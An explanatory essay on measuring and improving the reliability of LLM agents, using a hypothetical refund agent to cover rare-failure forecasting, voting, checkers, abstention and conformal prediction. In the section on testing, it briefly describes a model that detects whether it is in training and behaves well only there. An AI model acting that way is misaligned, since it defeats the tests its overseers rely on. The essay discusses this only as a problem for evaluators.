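The shop can run many copies of the agent at once, so 30,000 test runs needn't take three months. Judging the results is harder. If the automatic grader detects only 80% of failures, 30,000 runs with no detected failures show a rate below 1 in 8,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If it also flags one good run in 1,000, someone has to review about 30 false alarms. Grading errors like these are common in existing benchmarks. When Sediqin and colleagues reran the graders of Agents' Last Exam on the saved outputs, between two and nine recorded passes per model came out as failures.

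### Why testing can't certify an airliner

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this limit takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. Running day and night, 10,000 test computers would need 34 years to complete those hours.

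Butler and Finelli also considered two ways round this. The first is to use reliability growth models, which predict how reliable a program will become from its history of failures and repairs during development. Butler and Finelli found that these models also need far too much testing to reach such low rates. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and hope that the versions don't fail together. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But checking for independence means looking for joint failures, and a test long enough to find them would be about as impractical as the original one.

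Their argument is about what tests can show and doesn't imply that the software is unsafe. Engineers can also use evidence from the design, code analysis and mathematical proof. For a language model, most of that evidence is missing, because nobody wrote its internal rules or can yet reliably work out what they are. The refund shop doesn't need a rate as low as one in a billion, but for its rarest and most expensive failures it has the same problem as an aircraft manufacturer with only test results.

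### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail test gives the same result for a query that almost produced the unwanted behaviour as for one that came nowhere near it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) captures the difference by estimating each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a sampled output will show the behaviour. This may be small but nonzero even for a query that the model nearly always refuses. For a particular wording of the output, a tester can calculate the probability directly from the model's token probabilities, so even a probability of one in 100 million can be measured without drawing 100 million samples.

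The method then asks how high the largest of these probabilities will be among many more queries. It converts each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. It takes the ten highest scores in the test and fits a straight line,

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$. The slope $a$ is negative because higher scores are rarer. Setting the share to $1/n$ gives a forecast of the highest score among $n$ queries:

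$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}.$$

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent halves from −8 to −4 when the queries are ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, it halves again to −2 for one query in 10,000 and to −1 for one in 100,000. So even if the worst query in the test would elicit the behavior only once in 10,000 attempts, we would expect a deployment with 100,000 queries to include one that elicits it about once in ten attempts.

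Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the actual one 72% of the time. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than a factor of ten.

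They also tried a less hostile setting, in which 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) might lead the model to choose a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question. The predicted maximum was off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.14 when no prompt in the test had gone above 0.5, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

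Developers can use forecasts of this quality as a warning that a behaviour absent from the test will probably appear in use, but the forecasts aren't accurate enough to show that an agent meets a tolerance of one in a million. The deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues suggest that the trend would continue to billions of queries, but they didn't test this. They also drew test and deployment queries from the same distribution.

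*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives two conditions for the forecast to work. The line must stay straight over the whole range the deployment reaches, which it doesn't for many common distributions, including the normal one. The test must also include the kinds of task that score highest in use. Suppose the refund agent's worst failures come from a type of claim that makes up one request in 10,000. A test of 1,000 requests will probably contain none, while a month of 10,000 will probably contain at least one. The ten highest test scores would then all come from ordinary claims, and the forecast could be far too low. In one of the paper's examples, which used natural prompts, the highest deployment scores lay above the fitted line.

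### Estimating one in a billion

Researchers have also tried to measure very small probabilities by choosing the inputs or by looking inside the model. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods on a problem small enough that they could check the answers. The task was to estimate how often a particular rare token would be the model's most probable next token, for models with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of random text. They found the true values, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running each model on about four billion random texts of each kind. The estimation methods could use only 65,536 runs, in which ordinary sampling would usually have produced no examples.

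Importance sampling draws dangerous inputs more often than they occur in use and corrects for this afterwards. If $P(x)$ is the frequency of input $x$ in use and $Q(x)$ is its frequency in the test, each failure counts as $P(x)/Q(x)$ of a failure. Suppose the refund agent fails only on a type of claim that makes up one request in 10,000. If half of the shop's test requests are claims of this type, each failure counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. If 50 of 1,000 test runs fail, the estimated failure rate in use is $0.05 \times 1/5{,}000$, or one in 100,000. The shop can measure such a low rate with 1,000 runs only because it already knows which type of claim the agent fails on.

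The other approach doesn't need an example of a failure. Wu and Hilton recorded the numbers inside the model just before it scored the tokens, split each set into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. That turned 65,536 samples into about four billion artificial ones. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently. It did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

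Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods that look inside the model because importance sampling depends on finding inputs that fail. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a given code is infeasible, but the probability that a random input produces it is easy to estimate because the codes behave like random numbers.

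Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested importance sampling and the recombination method in the same setting. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no failing input and returned an estimate of zero, which is the most dangerous kind of error. The recombination method tended to overestimate because its two parts weren't really independent. They also object that, before scoring each method's estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them using the true probabilities, which nobody has in a real deployment.

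The new method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one case in ten reaches the first level of danger, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, then six levels give a probability of one in a million, and the tester can estimate each step from a modest number of samples. The samples are artificial internal states of the model, so the result depends on how well they resemble real ones. The new method was more accurate in the one-layer and four-layer models when missed dangers and false alarms counted about equally. If missed dangers counted as much worse, the recombination method could still be the better choice, because its estimates erred on the side of caution.

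All of these tests concern a single token chosen by a very small model. The refund agent writes thousands of tokens over 20 steps, and its failures depend on what a database or a customer sends back. Relying on these methods for such a system today would be a mistake, although importance sampling is useful when the shop already suspects that a particular type of request causes failures.

### When use differs from the test

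A measured failure rate holds only for the conditions of the test, however many runs the tester makes. Real customers, for example, may word their requests differently from those in the test. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, many models did noticeably worse, although most handled simulated tool failures well. Some customers will also look for wordings that get them a refund they aren't owed. A failure that occurs once in a million ordinary requests can become common, because whoever finds the wording that triggers it can reuse it and tell others.

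Testers can make their inputs more realistic. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a method by Williams and colleagues that estimates how often a model misbehaves in conversations resembling real use. The rule of three still applies to this method, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that direct testing has limited resolution for infrequent behaviour.

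The provider may also replace the model, and the new version may vary more between runs than the one the shop tested. Sediqin and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 varied less between runs than Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench but more on Agents' Last Exam. Those differences might be due to chance, but they give the shop no reason to skip testing a new version.

Testing is hardest when a system behaves differently because it is being tested. Wu and Hilton discuss a model that looks for clues about whether it is in training or in use and behaves well only in training. Extra runs wouldn't help if they all contained the same clues. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of a catastrophic output over a distribution of inputs wide enough to give anything the model could meet in use at least a tiny probability. The tester would then need to estimate extremely small probabilities, which so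 far has worked only for single tokens in models with up to four layers.

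## How far can repetition, voting and checking reduce errors?

The shop can also reduce the refund agent's errors by running it three times on each request and following the majority. This works only if the runs don't all make the same mistake, and the shop has to hold back any payment until the vote is over.

The mathematician John von Neumann, in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures from 1952, published in 1956), showed that reliable computation is possible with unreliable parts. He imagined three copies of a circuit doing the same calculation and feeding their results into a switch that outputs the majority result. If each copy is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others, at least two are wrong with probability $3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3$. The switch also malfunctions with probability $\varepsilon$, so the output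 is wrong with probability

$$\eta' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3).$$

If each copy is wrong 10% of the time and the switch that takes the vote fails once in 1,000, a majority vote among three copies cuts the error rate to 2.9%. A majority vote among three such groups cuts it to 0.35%, and another round cuts it to 0.10%. More rounds hardly help, because the last switch still fails once in 1,000. If the switches fail at least one time in six, voting raises the error rate, and after many rounds the output is no better than a coin toss.

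Tripling the circuit at every stage also requires too many parts. For a calculation with 160 stages, von Neumann found that it would multiply the number of parts by about $2 \times 10^{76}$. He therefore proposed carrying each signal on a bundle of wires. Replacing every wire with a bundle of 14,000 could let a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes average eight hours between errors, even if its parts failed once in 200 operations. Making the bundles 25% thicker would make the computer 1,600 times more reliable.

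Von Neumann acknowledged that this was impractical with the technology of the time. The calculation is valid only if errors are independent, so his design scrambles the wires between stages to keep errors from becoming correlated. He also assumed that a part always fails with the same probability, whatever its inputs and history, which he called unrealistic.

### Independent by design

The Miller–Rabin primality test, a fast way to check whether a large number is prime, doesn't have to assume independence because it chooses its own random numbers. Each round picks a random number, called the base, and runs a check that every prime passes. To test 91, for example, a program raises the base to the 45th power and divides by 91. If 91 were prime, the remainder would have to be 1 or 90. Base 2 leaves a remainder of 57, which proves that 91 isn't prime (it is 7 × 13). Base 9 leaves a remainder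 of 1, so 91 would pass a round that picked 9.

Mathematicians have proved that at most a quarter of the bases are misleading for any composite number. For 91, 18 of the 90 bases are misleading. Each round picks a base independently, so a composite number passes $k$ rounds with probability at most $4^{-k}$. After 20 rounds, that is less than one in a trillion.

A language model sampled with a new seed each time also makes independent draws for a given request, but nobody can guarantee that at most a quarter of them are wrong. If the refund agent misapplies the rule on split deliveries, it might be wrong in 90% of its runs on such a request, and repeating the request would then make the wrong answer look more certain.

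### When attempts share a cause of error

Suppose the refund agent makes the right decision in 90% of its attempts and its errors are independent. A majority of three attempts is right with probability

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972,$$

so the error rate drops from 10% to 2.8%.

Now suppose half of the errors come from a cause that affects every attempt, such as an outdated paragraph in the policy text. On 5% of requests, all three attempts are wrong. On the rest, each attempt is wrong independently with probability $q$. The overall error rate of a single attempt is still 10%, so $0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10$ and $q$ is about 5.3%. The vote is wrong with probability

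$$0.05 + 0.95\,(3q^2 - 2q^3) \approx 0.058.$$

Voting now leaves an error rate of 5.8% instead of 2.8%. Even a vote among 1,000 attempts would leave 5%, because voting can't remove a common-cause failure.

Voting can also increase the error rate. If the wrong action is more probable on a particular request, the majority will usually choose it. The table shows the effect of voting on the two mixtures of requests used earlier to compare sampling with greedy decoding.

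| Probability of the right action | Error with one attempt | Majority of three | Majority of very many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 on 95% of requests, 0.3 on the rest | 13.0% | 6.6% | 5% |
| 0.99 on 80% of requests, 0.4 on the rest | 12.8% | 13.0% | 20% |

For a single choice between two actions, a majority vote over a very large number of samples always picks the more probable one, so it fails as often as greedy decoding and uses far more compute. Voting is more useful when a model reasons before it answers. Several chains of reasoning may lead to the same right answer, and a vote adds up their probabilities, whereas greedy decoding follows only one chain.

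### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, models that tried to write out the whole solution succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed with more, as expected when uncorrected errors compound.

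Meyerson and colleagues called the model separately for each move. Each prompt gave the rules, the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model had to return the next move and the new position. The program repeated each call until one answer had $k$ more votes than any other.

To see how reliable this is, assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to the same answer. Each vote is right with probability $p$. If the right answer wins after $w$ wrong votes, it must have received $w+k$ right ones, and any particular sequence of those votes has probability $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$. Reversing every vote gives a mirror-image sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability $p^w(1-p)^{w+k}$. The sequence that the right answer wins is therefore $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as its mirror image, whatever the value of $w$. Every sequence that ends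 in a win has such a mirror image, so the overall chances of a right and a wrong result are in the same ratio, and

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + r^k}, \qquad \text{where } r = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

At $p = 0.99$ and $k = 3$, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 steps, which gives a 36% chance of completing a million steps without an error. With $k = 4$, errors are 99 times rarer and the chance rises to 99%. The average number of votes per step is about $k/(2p-1)$, so this improvement takes only a third more votes. The $k$ needed for a given chance of success grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

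This is affordable only if the steps are small. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, each correct with probability $p = 0.99$, only about one answer in 23,000 would have every move right. Matching votes would be so rare that the task would cost roughly 23,000 times as much.

Before the full run, the researchers measured several models' error rates on a sample of steps and chose GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't write out long reasoning first. They calculated that $k = 3$ would give at least a 95% chance of success. They also discarded every response that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Responses over roughly 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about once in 1,000 for shorter ones.

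Long responses were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. But when suspect responses were kept, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than if their errors had been independent. Discarding those responses removed some of these shared errors.

The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It needed at least three calls per move, more than three million in total, and the extra votes on difficult steps added very little to that number. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that the small model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. A more expensive reasoning model would have cost more in total even if it had made no errors and needed only one vote per step.

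This was a single run, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it would. One step came close to going wrong and took 18 votes. In the published examples of wrong answers to that step, the model read the wrong end of a list as the top of a peg, so it moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. Two of these answers described the resulting position differently, so the program counted them as votes for different answers. The wrong move might have been harder to outvote if the model had always described its result the same way.

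### What the puzzle supplied

The Towers of Hanoi has several convenient features that most work lacks. The researchers already knew how to divide it into steps and gave the model a working strategy. The model needs only the current position and the previous move to choose the next move. Each step has one right answer, so a program can count votes by checking whether answers are identical. The researchers could measure the error rate in advance because they knew the right answers. A wrong vote also did no harm, since no disk moved until the vote was over.

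Some of the refund agent's steps are like this, such as copying an order number from an email. Deciding whether the policy covers a scratched table is different, because every vote depends on the same policy text and the same model's understanding of it. The agent also has to work out its steps as it goes.

Meyerson and colleagues say they used the puzzle to test whether the method scales, and acknowledge that a conventional program can solve it. In preliminary experiments, they let the model divide up a task by itself. With enough votes, this version multiplied five-digit numbers correctly every time and six-digit numbers 95% of the time. Like the puzzle, these problems have a single right answer, so the experiments don't show whether voting would work for tasks that need judgment.

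### Programs written by different people

If one agent keeps making the same mistake, a natural remedy is to use several different agents. Software engineers have tried something similar in N-version programming, where separate teams each write a version of the same program and the majority result is used. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, but few could afford it because N versions cost about N times as much as one.

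Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of a program, and each version went through a million automated tests. Jack Ganssle, who edits the engineering newsletter The Embedded Muse, reports that many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level, though only for the program they tested.

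The experiment was controversial, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that some proponents of N-version programming made inaccurate statements about it. Extra versions may still help, but the result means that a developer can't calculate the chance of a joint failure by multiplying the individual failure rates. That calculation requires the versions to fail independently, which isn't safe to assume without testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, found the arguments for independence too weak to make it an axiom.

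Language models have made it easy to produce extra versions of a program, and Shape of Code reports that people have started experimenting with multiple versions again. But versions written by a single model will probably share more mistakes than programs written by 27 different people.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It used the results of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another.

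| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Two models from the same company, or with the same architecture, were more likely to agree when both were wrong. So were more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities. A shop that chooses the three best models on the market may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

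The comparison with random choice exaggerates how much models have in common, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two people who had never met would also pick the same wrong answer more than a third of the time if one wrong answer was especially tempting. But shared errors make voting less effective, whatever their cause.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in the study got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six more, 36 of them did. (When every model disagrees with the answer key, the key itself may be wrong, so some of these may not be errors at all.)

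*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. When models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them picked the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting gives no way to identify which one.

The paper attributes the poor result to correlated errors. Some of the gap may come from weaker models outvoting the best one, but correlated errors probably explain much of it, because a majority vote of 15 independent models that were each right 80% of the time would be right 99.6% of the time. The paper recommends using better models or giving them the relevant legal texts instead of relying on consensus. Similarly, correcting the refund agent's policy text would help more than having a second and third model read the old one.

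### Generate many candidates and check each

If a program can check whether an answer is right, majority voting is unnecessary. The system can generate candidates until one passes, which is often easier than producing a right answer on the first attempt.

Mathematics has the best checkers. A proof checker is a program that checks whether every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the rules of logic. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes it as a checker without false positives, meaning it never accepts an invalid proof. If a model finds a valid proof in only 1% of its attempts, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one. The checker rejects the invalid attempts, so the model's randomness can't make it accept an incorrect proof.

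This guarantee covers only the statement the checker receives. Suppose the shop wants proof that its payment software never refunds more than the customer paid for an item. If a programmer formalises this as "never more than the total of the order", a model may find a valid proof, and the software could still refund £200 for a £20 lamp in a £200 order. Somebody has to check that the formal statement means what the shop intended.

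Most of the refund agent's work has no formal proof, but ordinary code can check parts of it. A program can compare the proposed payment with the recorded price and the purchase date with the returns deadline. If the records are right, these checks will catch a wrong amount however the agent reached it. But they can't establish whether the lamp was broken when it arrived.

### When the checker makes mistakes

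Unit tests run a program on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They can miss errors because they can't cover every input. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of a task in which the program must return all the positive numbers in a list. One model's solution wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

Suppose 20% of a model's candidates are correct and the checker accepts all of these, along with 5% of the incorrect ones. Out of 100 candidates, it accepts 20 correct ones and 4 incorrect ones, so the share of accepted candidates that are correct is

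$$\frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.05} = 83\%.$$

Checking has raised accuracy from 20% to 83%, but generating more candidates won't raise it further. More candidates increase the chance that at least one will pass the check, but they don't make a passing candidate any more likely to be right.

Extra attempts can lower the accuracy of accepted answers because tasks differ in difficulty. For example, a model might solve half of its tasks in 90% of attempts and never solve the other half, while the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers. With one attempt per task, 94% of accepted answers would be right. With up to ten attempts, only 71% would be, because wrong answers to the tasks the model can't solve would have more chances to pass. With unlimited attempts, every task would end in an accepted answer, and only about half of those answers would be right.

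Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in two sets of programming tasks. They used the original unit tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to see which accepted programs were correct. Programs that passed the original tests were more often incorrect when they came from weaker models. For some of these models, even unlimited attempts could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

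They then gave each correct program one point and subtracted points for each incorrect one accepted. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computing was free. When the penalty was high enough, it was better not to try. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and the tasks were short, so the best number of attempts will differ for other models and tasks. But the limit applies to any checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers, however good the model is.

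*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass a fixed check more often than those from weaker models. This is compatible with the findings of Stroebl and colleagues, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes but the remaining ones are harder to spot. Suppose a new model raises the share of correct candidates from 20% to 60%, while the checker's false acceptance rate rises from 5% to 15%. If the checker accepts every correct candidate, the share of accepted candidates that are correct rises from 83% to 91%. A developer who still assumed a false acceptance rate of 5% would expect 97% and underestimate the errors by a factor of almost three.

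Using another language model as the checker brings back the problem of shared errors. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark those of other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the marker, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the marker had made the same mistake.

Adding judges may not help. If a particular wrong answer fools each judge 60% of the time, a majority of three judges will accept it 65% of the time and a majority of 15 will accept it 79% of the time, even if the judges decide independently. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns of this effect when judges share blind spots, and recommends remeasuring the checker's error rates whenever the model that generates the candidates changes. The shop would need a sample of refund decisions that people had checked against the evidence, because comparing one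 model's verdicts with another's could miss mistakes that both models make.

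## When should a system abstain, and what can be guaranteed about its errors?

The shop can let the refund agent abstain, which means passing a claim to a clerk without deciding it, instead of checking every decision the agent makes. This lowers the number of wrong decisions only if the agent abstains on claims it would have got wrong. The shop therefore needs a confidence score that tends to be lower when the agent is wrong.

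### Calibration and discrimination

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use a weather forecaster to explain degrees of calibration in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The weakest degree requires the average forecast to match the overall share of rainy days. The strictest requires a match at every forecast value. For example, it should rain on about 10% of the days with a 10% forecast. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning passes even the strictest test, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

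The forecasts lack discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures (or wet days from dry ones). A common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, counting a tie as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

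Suppose the refund agent decides 90% of damage claims correctly. If it reports 90% confidence every time, it is calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its scores don't discriminate between right and wrong decisions. If it instead reports 99% for every right decision and 98% for every wrong one, it is badly calibrated but has an AUROC of 1. The shop could easily use these scores once it learned from past cases that 98% means the decision is wrong. Adjusting the constant 90% score wouldn't help, because every claim would still have the same score. In the Princeton study of agent reliability, recent models had improved on one benchmark in calibration but not in discrimination.

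A calibrated system can be wrong every time. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model has no calibration error if it always gives wrong answers and always reports 0% confidence.

### Where a confidence score comes from

The model already computes a probability for every token, so a score based on these probabilities takes the least extra computation. Multiplying them gives the probability of one exact text. But the agent can word the same decision in many ways, so a long reply has a tiny probability even if the decision was never in doubt. Oh and colleagues add that most leading models don't consistently provide token probabilities to users.

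Another method runs the model several times and measures how far the answers agree in meaning. Suppose eight runs on the same claim give eight differently worded replies, six approving the refund and two refusing it. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 3 bits. Grouping the replies by meaning gives shares of 75% and 25%, and an entropy of 0.81 bits, which is called the discrete semantic entropy. This method needs eight runs instead of one. It can also miss errors that the runs share, since the entropy would be zero if all eight applied the same outdated rule.

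The shop can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This requires almost no extra computation and works with any model, but no theory explains why the number should be right. Oh et al. expect stated confidence to become inflated and less reliable as an agent's context fills with noisy results.

### When is it worth answering?

Suppose a right answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. A system with probability $p$ of being right can expect $p - (1-p)L$ points if it answers. That is more than zero when $p$ exceeds $L/(1+L)$. An examiner who wants answers only above a confidence of $t$ should therefore set the penalty at

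$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3, so the expected score from answering is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points at 80% confidence and $-0.2$ points at 70% confidence. The penalty is 1 at $t = 0.5$ and 9 at $t = 0.9$.

The shop can work out its own threshold. If a wrong decision costs £15 and a clerk's review costs £3.75, the agent should decide a claim itself only when its chance of being wrong is below 3.75/15, or 25%. That is a threshold of 0.75. (This assumes that the clerk gets it right.)

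Most tests of language models do not penalize errors, so a guess scores at least as well as "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential evaluations and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" may score lower than a reply with factual errors.

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses one, it scores −56 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was lower because it abstained more often, since it did slightly better than o4-mini when both were instructed to guess.

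Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident because mistakes are penalised 3 points. If the penalty is hidden, whether a model that abstains often outscores one that rarely abstains depends on the penalty. If the penalty is stated, the model can adjust when it abstains, and a tester can compare its accuracy and errors across thresholds. They call the ability to adjust correctly behavioural calibration, which doesn't require the model to report a percentage.

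### Fewer errors, fewer answers

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to abstain on SimpleQA. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the system gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows the results without and with this check when the question didn't mention a penalty. (The last three columns are worked out from rounded scores, so they may be off by a point or two.)

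| Model | Right | Wrong | Answered | Share of answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 99% → 70% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 93% → 56% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 96% → 51% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 67% → 54% | 45% → 37% |

For every model, the check lowered coverage, which is the share of questions a system answers. It removed more wrong answers than right ones, but losing the right ones lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. Many errors remained because a model can give the same wrong answer twice.

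Stating the penalty made the models abstain more often, but not often enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. Newer models may be better at this. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold.

Abstaining too often also costs money. Suppose the refund agent would get 100 of its 10,000 monthly requests wrong, and the 200 requests with the lowest confidence include 50 of those errors. Passing these 200 to a clerk costs £750 and prevents £750 of harm, so the shop breaks even. Passing on another 800 that include 30 more errors costs a further £3,000 and prevents £450 of harm. If the confidence score were unrelated to whether the agent was right, all 1,000 reviews would find only about ten errors.

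The agent can make these reviews faster by explaining the problem. Kirchhof and colleagues suggest that a system should explain why it is uncertain, which options remain and what information would resolve the uncertainty. A clerk can act faster on a message that the photograph doesn't show the broken leg than on a confidence score of 62%.

### Conformal prediction

A confidence threshold doesn't guarantee an error rate, because the scores may be badly calibrated. Conformal prediction gives a guarantee whatever the quality of the scores, by returning a set of possible answers instead of one. Suppose the refund agent chooses between a full refund, a partial refund, a replacement and a refusal, and the shop wants the right decision to be missing from the set at most 10% of the time. The procedure has four steps:

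1. Take 99 past claims whose right decision is known and which nobody used to train or adjust the agent.
2. Give each claim a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right decision. A high score means the right decision looked unlikely to the model.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new claim, score every possible decision in the same way and return all those at or below the threshold, which here means every decision with a probability of at least 15%.

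If the model assigns 70% probability to a full refund, 20% to a partial refund, 8% to a replacement and 2% to a refusal, the set contains the full and partial refunds.

The guarantee depends on one assumption, called exchangeability. It means that every order of the 100 claims (the 99 old ones and the new one) is equally likely, as it would be if all of them came independently from the same source. The new claim's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. (Ties can only raise this probability.) In general, with $n$ past cases and a target error rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score with rank

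$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If that rank is larger than $n$, the method has to return every option. To guarantee an error rate of one in a million without doing so, the shop would need 999,999 past cases.

Nothing in the argument requires a good model. With a poor one, the guarantee still holds, but the sets are larger and less useful.

### Why the guarantee is only an average

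Suppose 90% of claims are domestic and 10% are from overseas. The sets could contain the right decision for 99% of domestic claims and only 9% of overseas ones, and the overall figure would still be 90%. The shop can get a separate guarantee for overseas claims if it has enough past ones to calculate a separate threshold.

The guarantee also averages over the possible samples of 99 past claims. A sample with unusually easy cases gives too low a threshold. If the scores have no ties and the claims are independent, the true success rate varies between samples, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points around 90%. A larger sample reduces this variation.

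A shop that uses the sets to decide when to abstain can easily misread the guarantee. It might let the agent act when the set contains a single decision and call a clerk otherwise. Suppose 800 of 1,000 claims have single-decision sets. With a promised error rate of 10%, 100 of the 1,000 sets can miss the right decision, and all 100 could be among those 800. The agent would then be wrong on 12.5% of the claims it decided.

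### Removing claims and limiting losses

A language model can write too many different texts to list in a set, so researchers including Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (cited in Oh et al.) have instead applied conformal methods to the separate claims in an answer. The system gives each claim a confidence score and removes claims that score at or below a threshold.

To set the threshold, people check every claim in 99 past answers. For each answer, they record the confidence score of its highest-scoring false claim, or zero if it has none. The threshold is the 90th smallest of these scores. By the same ranking argument, the highest-scoring false claim in a new answer has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold, in which case the system removes it and every other false claim.

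Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the refund agent writes that the customer bought a lamp on 3 May (0.99), that she has 30 days to return it (0.95) and that the courier saw no damage (0.60). The system would delete the last statement. If it deleted all three, the guarantee would still hold but the customer would learn nothing. Deleting a true statement can also mislead her if the others depend on it.

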